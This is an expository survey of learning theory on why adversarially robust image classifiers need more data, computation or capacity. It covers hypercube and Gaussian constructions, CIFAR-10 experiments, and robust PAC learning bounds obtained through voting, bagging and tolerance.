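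The first d − 1 coordinates of an input are independent fair coin flips with values ±1, so they form a corner of a (d − 1)-dimensional hypercube. A function φ assigns a label, +1 or −1, to each of the 2^(d−1) corners. The last coordinate is the label multiplied by a small number δ:

$$y = \varphi(x_1,\dots,x_{d-1}), \qquad x_d = \delta\, y .$$

The learner does not know φ, which may be any of the 2^(2^(d−1)) possible functions.

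Clean classification is trivial because the sign of x_d always gives the right answer. A classifier that ignores x_d, rounds the other coordinates to ±1 and applies φ to the result is also always right, and it is robust to any change with an ℓ2 length below 1. But a learner has to learn φ to find this classifier.

To prove that this takes an enormous number of examples, Prach and Lampert consider an adversary who simply sets x_d to zero, a change of length δ. The classifier must now work out the label from the corner alone. If the training set contained that corner, the learner may know its label. If it did not, then on average over all functions φ the label is a fair coin flip, independent of everything in the training set. Since n examples cover at most n of the corners, the average robust error of any learning method is at least

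$$\frac12\left(1-\frac{n}{2^{\,d-1}}\right).$$

The best strategy is to memorise the corners in the training set and guess the rest. With n training examples and d coordinates, this gives an average robust error of ½(1 − 2^(−(d−1)))ⁿ, which is more than 49% when d is log₂ n + 7, rounded up. For 50,000 training examples, as in CIFAR-10, 23 coordinates are therefore enough to make every learner little better than guessing. At d = 23, reducing the error to 1% takes about 16 million examples, and each further coordinate doubles that number.

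In the hypercube model, as in the Bernoulli model, rounding undoes the changes to the large coordinates. The two models differ in how the label depends on those coordinates. In the Bernoulli model the label is a weighted vote of them, and one noisy example contains enough information about all the weights. In the hypercube model the label of one corner contains no information about the label of any other. Photographs are surely not like that, since similar pictures usually show the same kind of thing. The theorem therefore describes an extreme case and does not estimate how much data image classification needs.

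Prach and Lampert also proved that exponentially many examples always suffice. Suppose that all inputs lie in the cube [0,1]^d and that some classifier has perfect robust accuracy against ℓ∞ changes of size δ. (Here δ is the size of the attack, not of the tiny coordinate.) Inputs from different classes must then be at least 2δ apart, because otherwise the point halfway between them would need two labels. The nearest-neighbour rule gives an input the label of the closest training example. If a test input has a training example within δ, that example has the right label. If an adversary then moves the test input by δ/2, this example is still within 3δ/2 and every example of another class is at least 3δ/2 away, so the answer stays correct.

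Covering the cube with ⌈1/δ⌉^d boxes of side δ shows how many training examples make a close neighbour likely. Summed over all boxes, the probability that a test input lands in a box with none of the n training examples is at most ⌈1/δ⌉^d/(e·n), which is below 1% once n reaches 37·⌈1/δ⌉^d.

The guarantee is of no practical use for photographs, because with 3,072 coordinates and an attack of 8/255 it requires a number of images with about 3,700 digits. This is far too pessimistic, since real images occupy only a small part of the cube. From the rate at which nearest-neighbour distances shrink as the data grow, Prach and Lampert estimated that CIFAR-10 behaves as if it had about 28 dimensions. Even with so few dimensions, it would take at least 10³¹ training images for a typical test image to have one within an ℓ2 distance of about 1. Any method that becomes robust with fewer images must use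 more structure than closeness in pixel values.

### Fragile features in CIFAR-10

Prach and Lampert tested whether photographs contain anything like the tiny coordinate. They used principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions in the space of images and orders them by how much the images vary along each. They projected the CIFAR-10 images onto selected groups of these directions, then trained an ordinary convolutional network and a 1-Lipschitz network on the result. A 1-Lipschitz network's scores change by no more than the ℓ2 length of the change in the input, so it can certify that an answer will stay the same within a given radius, here 36/255, or about 0.14.

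| Components kept | Share of variance | Clean test accuracy, ordinary network | Certified robust accuracy, training images | Certified robust accuracy, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% | 64% | 31% |
| 1–512 | 98% | 91% | 89% | 61% |
| 513–3,072 | 2% | 85% | 9% | 9% |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74% | 86% | 65% | 35% |
| All | 100% | 94% | 93% | 62% |

Components 513 to 3,072 together hold about 2% of the variance, yet an ordinary network reaches 85% clean accuracy on them. The last 1,024 components hold only 0.02%, and the network still reaches 39%, compared with 10% for guessing. A robust classifier can barely use such faint signals because a small perturbation can overwrite them.

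The first 16 components behave more like the corners of the hypercube. They hold most of the variance, and a 1-Lipschitz network can fit them robustly, reaching 97% certified accuracy on the training images when trained without random crops and flips. But what it learns from them generalizes poorly to new images. Prach and Lampert combined these 16 components with the faint ones and left out everything in between. The resulting real dataset shows a milder form of the pattern in their theorem, with 86% clean accuracy but only 35% certified robust accuracy.

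However, this pattern appears only after components 17 to 512 are removed, and complete images contain those components. A classifier that uses only the first 512 components can reach 91% clean and 61% certified accuracy, nearly as much as with the whole image. So CIFAR-10 has fragile features that predict the class well, but a classifier can be accurate without them. The experiment does not measure how much of the difference between 94% clean and 62% certified accuracy is due to these features, and part of that difference may come from loose certificates.

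In 2019 Ilyas and colleagues defined a feature as any function of the input that correlates with the label, so a fragile feature need not be a straight direction in the space of images. They called a feature non-robust if a small perturbation can destroy or reverse the correlation. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the 2019 paper's best-known experiment on CIFAR-10. They altered each training image until an ordinary network represented it internally much like some other image, and then gave it the other image's label. To a person, the resulting training set looks mislabelled, with a dog labelled "ship", for example. A new network trained on this set still classified 81.5% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 94.1% after ordinary training. The barely visible alterations must therefore contain patterns that also predict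 the class in real photographs.

Some adversarial examples instead exploit an accident of one particular network. Crawford and colleagues call these adversarial bugs. To detect them, they trained four more networks that differed from the attacked one only in their random starting weights, and measured how much each attack changed the outputs of these four. At ε = 1/255, about half of the successful attacks on an ordinary network had almost no effect on the others. At ε = 8/255, only 0.1% had so little effect. They also built training sets from attacks designed not to transfer to other networks. Networks trained on these sets scored 11.3% or less on real test images, which is about chance.

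At the usual attack size, then, nearly all successful attacks on an ordinary network change features that really predict the class. This fits Prach and Lampert's explanation. If a robust network can't use many of the features an ordinary network learns from, it must learn more from the rest, which plausibly takes more examples.

### When the classes are far apart

Robust learning can require many examples even when a wide gap separates the classes. In the hypercube data, any two inputs from different classes differ by 2 in at least one coordinate. This leaves plenty of room for a robust boundary, but learning where the boundary runs still takes exponentially many examples.

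Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2020), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*, show that the distance between classes does matter for linear classifiers. They assume that some linear classifier has zero robust error against changes of size r. The max-margin algorithm, which picks the flat boundary farthest from the nearest training examples, then has an expected clean error of at most order ρ²/n, where n is the number of training examples and ρ is the diameter of the data divided by the widest possible margin. This bound does not depend on the dimension d. But they also prove that for every learning method and every n, there is a distribution that meets the assumption, with ρ below a fixed constant, on which the expected robust error is at least of order d/n. Reaching a given robust error can therefore take on the order of d times as many examples as reaching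 the same clean error.

The gap is large when robustness to perturbations of size r is only just possible. Only one flat boundary is then robust, and the learner can locate it only from examples at the very edge of each class. The number of such examples it needs grows with the dimension. Separating the unaltered inputs perfectly is easy, because many other boundaries do so.

The dependence on the dimension disappears when a flat boundary separates the classes and stays at least a distance γ from every perturbed input. For this case, Bhattacharjee and colleagues combine adversarial training with the perceptron algorithm. Starting from w = 0, the method takes each training example in turn and finds the allowed version z that is worst for the current weights. If w misclassifies z, the method adds yz to w, where y is the example's label. With n training examples, the expected robust error is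 at most of order (D/γ)²/n, where D is the diameter of the set of all perturbed inputs. For linear problems of this kind, the amount of data that robustness requires therefore depends on how close the attack comes to the largest one that any linear classifier could withstand. This result does not cover the Gaussian model, because its noise makes the classes overlap and leaves no margin.

Photographs of different classes do seem to be well separated. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) reports that in four image datasets the distance between classes is much larger than the usual size of an attack. But the perceptron result also requires a flat boundary in the space of pixel values, and no flat boundary separates photographs of cats from photographs of dogs with a large margin.

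### Whether accuracy and robustness conflict

A shortage of data is only one explanation for the low robust accuracy of image classifiers. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argue in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that clean and robust accuracy may conflict even with unlimited data.

The proof uses a simple distribution. The first coordinate of an input equals the label y with probability p, say 95%, and −y otherwise. Each of the other d coordinates is Gaussian with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, each Gaussian coordinate is almost useless alone, but the sign of their average gives the right label 99.9% of the time.

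An ℓ∞ adversary with ε = 2η can shift the mean of every weak coordinate from ηy to −ηy. An attacked input whose first coordinate is right then has exactly the same distribution as an unaltered input from the other class whose first coordinate is wrong. A classifier gives the same answers to both, and these answers are right for one and wrong for the other. Now take a classifier with 99% clean accuracy. It errs on at most 1% of all inputs, and so on at most a fifth of the 5% whose first coordinate is wrong. It therefore answers correctly on at most a fifth of the attacked inputs whose first coordinate is right, which make up 95% of the total. This limits its robust accuracy to 19%. (Correct answers on the remaining attacked inputs would cost more clean accuracy than they add in robust accuracy.) In general,

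$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\times\text{clean error}.$$

A classifier that uses only the first coordinate has 95% standard accuracy and 95% robust accuracy, and no classifier exceeds 95% on both. This limit comes from the distribution itself, so it holds even with infinite training data.

Measurements by Tsipras and colleagues fit this explanation. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training at ε = 8/255 raised robust accuracy from 0% to 41.9% but lowered clean accuracy from 92.2% to 79.6%. Their best evidence is perhaps the effect of dataset size. With few training images, adversarial training improved clean accuracy, especially on MNIST, but as they added images, the benefit shrank and eventually became a loss.

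The main reply is that an accurate and robust classifier does exist for photographs. If two classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that picks the class of the nearest member is perfectly accurate, both on clean images and under attacks smaller than r. The distances reported in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* suggest that common image datasets are this well separated for the usual attack sizes. People also recognise most photographs correctly and do not notice such small changes. A larger collection might contain a few closer pairs, but these could hardly explain a loss of tens of percentage points in accuracy.

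Tsipras and colleagues answer that people make more mistakes than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because people ignore fragile features. They add that networks may depend on such features even where a perfect robust classifier exists. This is compatible with a shortage of data, because the nearest-member classifier above needs to know every possible member of each class. A learner with 50,000 images is far from knowing them all. Until it has enough data to use the robust features well, giving up the fragile ones will lower its clean accuracy.

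A trade-off in experiments is therefore weak evidence that the goals conflict in principle. Prach and Lampert trained the same architecture with two settings of its loss function. One gave 93.2% clean accuracy and 0% certified robust accuracy, and the other gave 76.8% and 61.7%. No setting they tried did well on both, as one would expect under either explanation. If an inherent conflict alone explained robust accuracy near 50%, the robust features of a photograph would have to identify its subject only about half the time, and human vision is evidence against that.

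### Whether robust classifiers are too hard to compute

*Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) argues that classifiers may lack robustness because no practical algorithm can extract a robust classifier from the data, even though the data are sufficient.

The case against a shortage of data is a counting argument. If the learner knows that one of N candidate classifiers has a small robust error, it can test them all on attacked versions of the training examples and keep the one with the fewest errors. A bad candidate is unlikely to do well on many examples, so order log N examples are enough for a fixed target error. If the centre in the Gaussian model is one of the 2^d vectors of ±1, there are 2^d candidates and order d examples are enough, though the search may take exponential time.

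The argument depends on the number of candidates. The hypercube family has 2^(2^(d−1)) of them, and the logarithm of that number is exponential in d, so the two results do not contradict each other. For natural images, Bubeck and colleagues suppose that a neural network can approximately generate each class. The number of examples needed is then roughly proportional to the number of weights in that network times its depth. A generator of realistic photographs can have many millions of weights, so "relatively few" examples may still be far more than the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10.

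Bubeck and colleagues give an example of a computationally hard task in which the useful signal is hidden in a few unknown directions. Along these directions the two classes concentrate around different values, but both match a Gaussian in mean, variance and many higher moments. In all other directions both classes are Gaussian noise. One extra coordinate is 0 for one class and a small number ρ for the other, which makes clean classification easy. An adversary who can change an input by more than ρ can erase this difference, and the learner must then find the hidden directions. On the order of d examples contain enough information to find them. But they prove that any algorithm that learns only from approximate averages over the data, such as logistic regression or stochastic gradient descent, needs exponentially many steps to do so.

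*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) extends the result to all efficient algorithms, under a standard assumption from cryptography. In its construction, the first bit of each input reveals the class. The other bits are truly random in one class and the output of a pseudo-random generator in the other. Without a secret key, nobody can efficiently tell that output from random bits, so after an adversary resets the first bit, a learner could classify the input only by breaking the generator. Someone with the key can classify robustly, but *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, 2019) points out that the known efficient method tolerates only a fixed number of changed bits, however long the input. The paper overcomes this limit with error-correcting codes, constructing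 tasks where an efficient classifier withstands changes to an eighth of the bits but no efficient learner can find a useful robust classifier. It also constructs tasks where a robust classifier exists but none runs efficiently.

Degwekar and colleagues give the best argument against generalizing from their own examples. They prove that any task for which an efficient robust classifier exists but is hard to learn would yield a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to invert. Much of cryptography relies on such functions, and it would be very surprising if sorting photographs of cats and dogs yielded one. They cautiously conclude that efficient algorithms for natural tasks probably exist and that researchers have not found them yet. The caution is necessary because they count a task as hard only if a single efficient attack defeats every efficient learner, and a task could be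 hard in a weaker sense without yielding a one-way function.

Experiments also provide evidence against a purely computational barrier. If current algorithms could not extract a robust classifier from any realistic number of images, extra images would hardly help. In Prach and Lampert's experiments, adding images raised robust accuracy much more than training longer on the same images.

### Whether robust classifiers need enormous networks

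In *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) attribute the difficulty to the size of the network. They study networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. When the classes are well separated, such a network needs at most about N·d parameters, up to logarithmic factors, to classify N training examples robustly, where d is the input dimension. For CIFAR-10, that is roughly 150 million. But for low robust error on new inputs, the network needs a number of parameters that, in the worst case, grows exponentially with d. This remains true when a flat boundary separates the unaltered classes, and for arbitrarily small attacks. If the data lie on a k-dimensional surface within the larger space, the required size falls but is still exponential in k.

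These results match the large gap between robust training and test accuracy on CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues conjecture that the gap is due to the limited expressive power of practical networks, not to the training algorithms. *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (2025) proves that when fitting the training data robustly is much harder than fitting them in the ordinary way, either robust accuracy has an upper limit, which may be low, or robustness on the training set does not carry over to new inputs.

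The hypercube data illustrate why network size can matter. If a class of networks contained a robust classifier for every function φ, it could label the 2^(d−1) corners in every possible way. Its VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that a class can label in every possible way, would then be at least 2^(d−1). The VC dimension of ReLU networks grows only polynomially with the number of parameters, so these networks would need a number of parameters exponential in d.

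This also means that Prach and Lampert's theorem cannot by itself show that data are the bottleneck, since on their distribution the number of examples, the computing time and the network size must all grow exponentially together. The Gaussian model separates the explanations much better, because there the learner lacks only data. Averaging is a fast algorithm, a linear classifier is as small as a classifier can be, and with enough examples and a moderate attack its clean and robust accuracy are both close to 100%.

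For photographs the answer is less certain. Prach and Lampert trained 1-Lipschitz networks that fit the CIFAR-10 training set almost perfectly, in one case with certificates against changes of length 1, about seven times their usual radius. They conclude that capacity is not the current limit, but acknowledge that this shows only that the networks are large enough for the existing training images. Li and colleagues would expect this, since their theorem allows a network of moderate size to fit the training set. Their lower bound, however, concerns the worst distribution of a given kind, and photographs may be much easier. Adding training images while keeping the network fixed is a better test. If the network's size were the limit, robust accuracy on new images would not improve, but in Prach and Lampert's experiments it does.

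## Whether robustness costs more data in the worst case

The Gaussian and hypercube results each concern a specially chosen family of distributions. Learning theorists more often fix a class of classifiers and ask how many examples a learner needs for any distribution. The best known bound for robust learning was once exponentially larger than the one for clean learning. Montasser removed this exponential gap in August 2026. A month later, *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) proved that in this worst-case sense robustness takes no more data than clean accuracy, up to a constant factor. Both results require the learner to combine many classifiers by majority vote.

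### PAC learning and the VC dimension

The usual framework is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. The learner receives a class H of classifiers, such as all networks with a certain architecture, and n examples from an unknown distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must output a classifier whose error is at most η above that of the best member of H, and the same n must suffice for every distribution. The realisable case assumes that some member of H makes no errors, and the agnostic case does not.

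The VC dimension d measures how flexible H is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that H can label in every possible way. Suppose inputs are single numbers and H contains all thresholds, which are classifiers that output +1 from some point upwards and −1 below it. A threshold can give one input either label, but no threshold labels the smaller of two inputs +1 and the larger −1, so d = 1. Classifiers that output +1 inside an interval and −1 outside it can label two inputs in all four ways, but they cannot label three inputs +1, −1, +1 in increasing order, so d = 2. Linear classifiers on p coordinates have d = p if their boundary passes through the origin.

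Thresholds also show why a small VC dimension keeps the number of examples low. If we draw n + 1 examples, leave one out, and pick any threshold that fits the other n, the threshold can be wrong on the left-out example only if that example is the highest negative or the lowest positive. Every other example has a training example with the same label between it and the threshold, so it is labeled correctly. At most 2 of the n + 1 examples can therefore cause a mistake when left out. All the examples come from the same distribution, so the expected error after n examples is at most 2/(n + 1), and 199 examples are enough for an expected error of at most 1%.

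For classes in general, the best learners need a number of examples of order

$$\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\eta}\ \text{ (realisable)}, \qquad \frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\eta^2}\ \text{ (agnostic)},$$

and no learner can improve on these orders for every distribution.

Robust PAC learning replaces error with robust error, both for the learner and for the best member of H. For thresholds, this doesn't change the amount of data needed. If an adversary can move each input by up to r, the learner picks a threshold at least r away from all its training examples, and again only the two examples nearest the boundary can cause a mistake when left out.

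### A class that no single member can learn

*VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) gives a contrasting example, a class of VC dimension 1 that no proper learner can learn robustly, however many examples it sees. A proper learner must output a member of H, as a robust empirical risk minimiser does.

Their construction starts from 3m inputs, spaced so that their perturbation sets do not overlap. For every way of picking m of these inputs, the class contains one classifier. It answers +1 everywhere except at one point near each of its m picked inputs, where it answers −1. No two classifiers share any of these −1 points. All 3m inputs have the label +1, so every classifier is right on the unaltered inputs but fails under attack on the m inputs picked for it.

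The class could label two points in every way only if one classifier answered −1 on both and another answered −1 on only one of them. Those classifiers would then share a point where they answer −1, which is impossible because these points are private to each classifier. The VC dimension is therefore 1.

Now let the distribution be uniform over 2m of the inputs, with no information given to the learner about which ones. Some classifier in the class fails only on the m inputs that never occur, so its robust error is zero. With m = 100, a learner whose sample contains 100 different inputs can choose a classifier that is robust on all of them, but that classifier must fail on 100 of the 200 inputs outside the sample. Half of those 200 belong to the distribution, and nothing in the sample distinguishes them from the other half, so the classifier fails on about 50 of the 200 inputs in the distribution.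 In general, the expected robust error of a proper learner with m examples is at least 25% for some such distribution. Montasser and colleagues then combined classes of this kind for every m into a single class, still of VC dimension 1, on which proper learners fail at every sample size.

A learner that may output a classifier outside the class can solve this task easily. The majority vote of any three classifiers for a given m, which is not itself in the class, predicts +1 everywhere because at most one of the three predicts −1 at any point. It therefore has zero robust error.

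Montasser and colleagues proved that an improper learner, which may output a classifier outside H, succeeds for every class of finite VC dimension. Their learner trains robust empirical risk minimisers on many small subsets of the data and combines them by boosting, which adds classifiers that concentrate on the points earlier ones got wrong. A limited number of training examples determines the combined classifier, so its success on the remaining training examples carries over to new inputs.

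Their bound on the number of examples is of order d·d*/η, ignoring logarithmic factors. The dual VC dimension, d*, is the size of the largest set of classifiers in H for which every possible split into those that output +1 and those that output −1 is produced by some input. For linear classifiers d* is of the same order as d, but for some classes it reaches 2^(d+1) − 1, which is over two million at d = 20. Whether robust learning needs that many examples remained an open question for seven years.

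### Voting over resampled data

Montasser settled the question with bagging, which Leo Breiman introduced in 1996 and which trains the same method on many random resamples of the data and lets the resulting classifiers vote. In Montasser's version, each round picks a random number t between n/4 and n − 1, draws t examples with replacement from the first t training examples, and runs a robust empirical risk minimiser on them. In the realisable case, with order d* + log(1/δ) rounds, the majority vote has a robust error of order (d + log(1/δ))/n with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of examples needed is therefore linear in d, and the dual VC dimension d* now affects only the number of training runs.

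Voting helps because the adversary must find one altered input that about half of the classifiers get wrong, rather than one that fools a single classifier. If we fix one altered version of each input in advance, learning to label those versions is an ordinary problem with VC dimension at most d, and classifiers trained on random samples will rarely be wrong on them.

Hanneke and Shaeiri found their proof independently. They use a variant called binomial bagging, in which each resample includes any given training example with probability one half. Their argument for the realisable case is elementary enough to give in full.

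### The counting proof

The learner starts with n training examples on which some member of H makes no robust errors. For each of the 2ⁿ subsets A, it trains a classifier h_A by robust empirical risk minimisation on A. Each h_A makes no robust errors on A, because some member of H makes none. On any input, the learner outputs the majority vote of all the h_A.

As with thresholds, the proof leaves out each example in turn, forms the vote from the other n − 1, and checks whether this vote withstands every allowed change to the left-out example. Hanneke and Shaeiri show that q, the number of examples on which the vote fails, is at most 60d for any n and any adversary.

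For each failure i, we choose one altered version zᵢ of the input xᵢ that the vote gets wrong. These q points stay fixed from here on.

Half of all subsets omit example i, and they are exactly the subsets that take part in the vote without it. The vote is wrong at zᵢ, so at least half of their classifiers are wrong there. That is at least a quarter of all 2ⁿ classifiers. The same holds for each of the q points, so an average classifier is wrong on at least q/4 of them. It follows that at least one classifier in 16 is wrong on q/5 or more of the points. (If their share were s, the average could be no higher than s·q + (1 − s)·q/5, which reaches q/4 only when s is at least 1/16.)

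Each classifier gets some of the q points right and others wrong, and so produces a pattern of errors. There are 2^q conceivable patterns, but a class of VC dimension d can produce few of them. By the Sauer–Shelah–Perles lemma, their number is at most (eq/d)^d when q is at least d, where e ≈ 2.718. With d = 1 and q = 60, for example, the class produces at most 163 patterns out of about 10¹⁸. Many subsets must therefore share a pattern. At least one pattern with q/5 or more errors comes from no fewer than

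$$\frac{2^n}{16\,(eq/d)^d}$$

different subsets.

Yet a pattern with many errors cannot come from many subsets. If A contains example i, then h_A is right on every allowed version of xᵢ, including zᵢ. A classifier that is wrong at zᵢ must come from a subset without example i. So all the subsets that share the pattern omit the same q/5 or more examples, and at most 2^(n−q/5) subsets do that. Comparing the two counts gives

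$$2^{q/5} \;\le\; 16\left(\frac{eq}{d}\right)^{d}.$$

The number of training examples has cancelled out. The left side grows exponentially in q, and the right side only as a power of q. At q = 60d, the left side is 4,096^d and the right side is about 16 × 163^d, which is smaller. The inequality therefore fails at q = 60d, and it also fails for every larger q, so q is at most 60d.

By the same reasoning as for thresholds, the expected robust error after n examples is at most 60d/(n + 1). For d = 1, this guarantees an expected robust error of at most 1% after about 6,000 examples, 30 times as many as thresholds need, so the constant 60 is loose. For a guarantee that holds with probability 1 − δ, Hanneke and Shaeiri build such votes from prefixes of the data of different lengths and take a majority of those votes. The number of examples is then of order (d + log(1/δ))/η.

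The proof uses the perturbation set only to choose the points zᵢ, so the set's size and shape do not affect the bound. The bound is the same for tiny changes of colour as for arbitrary rotations. If the set contains only the unaltered input, robust learning is ordinary learning, which is known to need order d/η examples, so no bound that covers all perturbation sets can be of lower order.

For a particular perturbation set, robust learning may take far less data. Montasser and colleagues give the extreme case, where the adversary can turn any input into any other. Only classifiers that give every input the same label are then worth considering, and in the realisable case one example is enough to tell which label is correct. This works even if H contains every possible classifier and so has infinite VC dimension.

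### When no classifier is perfectly robust

In the agnostic case, h_A may be wrong on its own training examples, so the last step of the counting proof no longer works. Hanneke and Shaeiri instead compare the examples that a random subset keeps with those it omits. h_A minimises the number of robust errors on the kept examples, so it makes no more of them there than the classifier that is best on the whole training set. At the fixed points zᵢ, errors on the omitted examples can outnumber those on the kept ones by at most order √(dn) on average, because the predictions of a class with low VC dimension can correlate only weakly with the random choice of subset.

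A plain majority also discards too much information when the votes are nearly balanced. The learner therefore records the share of classifiers that answer +1 and uses separate examples to find the best cut-off for that share. If R* is the smallest robust error in H, the resulting classifier has, with probability at least 1 − δ, a robust error of at most

$$R^* + C\left(\sqrt{\frac{R^*\,(d+\log(1/\delta))}{n}}+\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}\right)$$

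for some constant C. Order (d + log(1/δ))/η² examples are thus enough, as in ordinary agnostic learning, and fewer when R* is close to zero. Montasser's own agnostic bound is larger by logarithmic factors in n.

### How many training runs a vote needs

Binomial bagging, taken literally, requires 2ⁿ training runs, one for each subset of the data. A random selection of subsets gives nearly the same vote, and the number of subsets needed depends mainly on d*. That number can still be very large, and Montasser proved that this is sometimes unavoidable.

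His theorem concerns learners that can access H only by running a robust empirical risk minimiser, as often as they like and on any data they like. For every d and every sample size, he constructs classes with VC dimension d and dual VC dimension d* = 2^(d+1) − 1. If a learner makes at most d* − 1 runs, its robust error exceeds 20% with probability at least one third for one of these classes and some distribution. At d = 10, 2,046 runs may not be enough, however much data the learner has.

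The reason is that the runs return too few classifiers to distinguish certain inputs. Montasser splits the returned classifiers into two groups and finds two inputs, one with the true label +1 and one with −1. One group labels both inputs −1, and the other labels both +1. Since each classifier gives the two inputs the same label, no combination of the classifiers can tell the inputs apart. In the construction, such a pair exists whenever the runs return fewer than d* classifiers. The robust classifier does distinguish the two inputs, but the minimiser is unlikely to return it because many other classifiers fit the training data equally well.

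Clean learning has no comparable requirement. According to Montasser, recent work shows that a majority vote of three ordinary empirical risk minimisers is an optimal learner. So in the worst case robustness requires more computation but no more data. However, the classes in the lower bound are artificial, and for many natural classes d* equals d or is at most a power of d.

### Why the gaps for particular distributions remain

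These theorems are consistent with the earlier proofs that robustness can require far more examples. The 2026 results compare clean learning on its hardest distribution with robust learning on its own hardest distribution. On any one distribution, both can need fewer examples than this shared worst-case order, and robust learning can still need far more than clean learning.

This happens in the Gaussian model. The natural class is the linear classifiers, which have VC dimension p, so the worst-case bound for a fixed target error is of order p. Clean learning takes one example and robust learning takes about √p, up to a logarithmic factor. Both are much smaller than p when p is large. Montasser and colleagues had already pointed out in 2019 that the Gaussian gap concerns particular distributions, which is a different kind of question.

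The number of examples needed for robust learning does sometimes reach the worst-case order set by the VC dimension. This happens on the separated linear data studied by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, where clean learning needs a number of examples that does not depend on p.

The hypercube task, in which one tiny coordinate reveals the label, requires more data for a different reason. A clean learner needs only the thresholds on that coordinate, a class of VC dimension 1, but a robust learner needs a class of VC dimension at least 2^(p−1), where p is the number of coordinates. With 23 coordinates, that is about 4.2 million, which is consistent with the roughly 16 million examples it took to reach 1% robust error.

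The 2026 theorems compare clean and robust learning of the same class. They do not imply that a class containing an accurate classifier also contains a robust one. On the hypercube data, even the best threshold on the tiny coordinate has a robust error of about one half, so a guarantee of coming close to it is worthless. If robustness requires a richer class, d increases, and so does the number of examples needed. This may well apply to photographs. Li and colleagues proved that robust networks sometimes have to be exponentially larger than accurate ones.

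### What this means for neural networks

For deep networks, the bounds are far too loose to be useful. With 50,000 training images, 60d/(n + 1) is below 100% only if d is at most 833, but the VC dimension of a modern image network is in the millions or more. The classical bounds for clean accuracy are equally uninformative for these networks, yet the networks classify well over 90% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. Their success must depend on properties of photographs and of the training process that the VC dimension does not capture. Robust accuracy may benefit much less from those properties. The worst-case bounds for clean and robust accuracy can therefore be of the same order even though Schmidt and colleagues measured a large difference between the two accuracies.

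The theorems also give no guarantee for a single adversarially trained model. Adversarial training produces one network from a class, like the proper learners that can fail in the 2019 construction. The result is slightly less severe for digital images, because their perturbation sets are finite. Attias and colleagues showed, as Montasser reports, that if every set has at most k members, a single robust empirical risk minimiser needs on the order of d·log k/η examples, up to further logarithms. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, each of the 3,072 colour values has at most 17 allowed settings, so k is up to 17^3,072 and its logarithm is about 10,000. A single minimiser would therefore succeed with enough data, but the guarantee requires about 10,000 times as much as clean learning. Montasser and colleagues note that for some classes proper learners cannot avoid a factor of log k, although voting removes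 it.

It is uncertain whether any of this explains the poor robust accuracy of real networks. Montasser and colleagues left open whether proper learners fail on any network class of practical interest. A large network can compute the majority vote of several smaller ones, so restricting the learner to a single network may matter less in practice than in the construction. Hanneke and Shaeiri see a similar parallel between voting and using very large networks, but they stress that it does not establish a formal equivalence.

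They also ask whether a vote over adversarially trained networks would improve robust generalisation or reduce robust overfitting. The theory does not settle this, since adversarial training only approximates the minimiser used in the proofs, and each network would be trained on only about half of the data. Even a vote that met the guarantee could fail on a small group of inputs, because robust error is an average over the whole distribution.

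### Tolerance for a slightly larger attack

Some researchers have tried to make a single training run sufficient by relaxing the learner's goal. In the version introduced by *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance* (2022), the adversary can still change an input by up to r, but the learner only has to do as well as the best member of H does against the larger radius (1 + γ)r. For a small γ this seems a minor concession, because nobody knows the exact size of a real attack. The paper proved a bound linear in d for this relaxed problem, but with a complicated learner.

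*Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2025) gives a simple learning algorithm. It trains one robust empirical risk minimiser against the larger radius. It then classifies each input by taking that classifier's majority answer over a ball of radius γr around the input, much as randomised smoothing does with noisy copies.

Smoothing erases the private points of the 2019 construction, because a single point has no volume. More generally, if the smoothed classifier is wrong on some version of an input within r, the original classifier must be wrong on at least half of a small ball around that version. This small ball lies inside the larger perturbation set and fills a share (γ/(1 + γ))^p of it. A finite collection of test points spread over the larger set is enough to detect an error region of that size, and finite sets increase the necessary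 data only by the logarithm of their size. In the realisable case the number of examples is, up to further logarithmic factors, of order

$$\frac{d\,\big(\log d + p\log(1+1/\gamma)\big)+\log(1/\delta)}{\eta}.$$

For a CIFAR-10 image and γ = 0.1, the term p·log(1 + 1/γ) is about 7,400. Montasser's bound lacks this term and requires no tolerance, but his learner may need a great many training runs, while the tolerant learner needs only one.

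Ashtiani and colleagues proved that even with tolerance, proper learners fail on some classes of VC dimension 1, so the smoothing step is essential. Tolerance does help proper learners on better-behaved classes. *Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance* (2022) gives a bound of order d·p/η², up to logarithms, for a variant of robust empirical risk minimisation on what it calls regular classes, which include bounded linear classifiers.

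### Robustness to most changes

Another relaxation ignores rare failures within the perturbation set. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) counts an input as a failure only if the classifier is wrong on more than a share ρ (for example, 1%) of its allowed versions. On CIFAR-10, the paper's training method beat all the alternatives it was tested against by six percentage points in robustness to 99% of the points in an ℓ∞ ball. The paper also states that learning to meet this weaker standard takes no more examples than ordinary learning.

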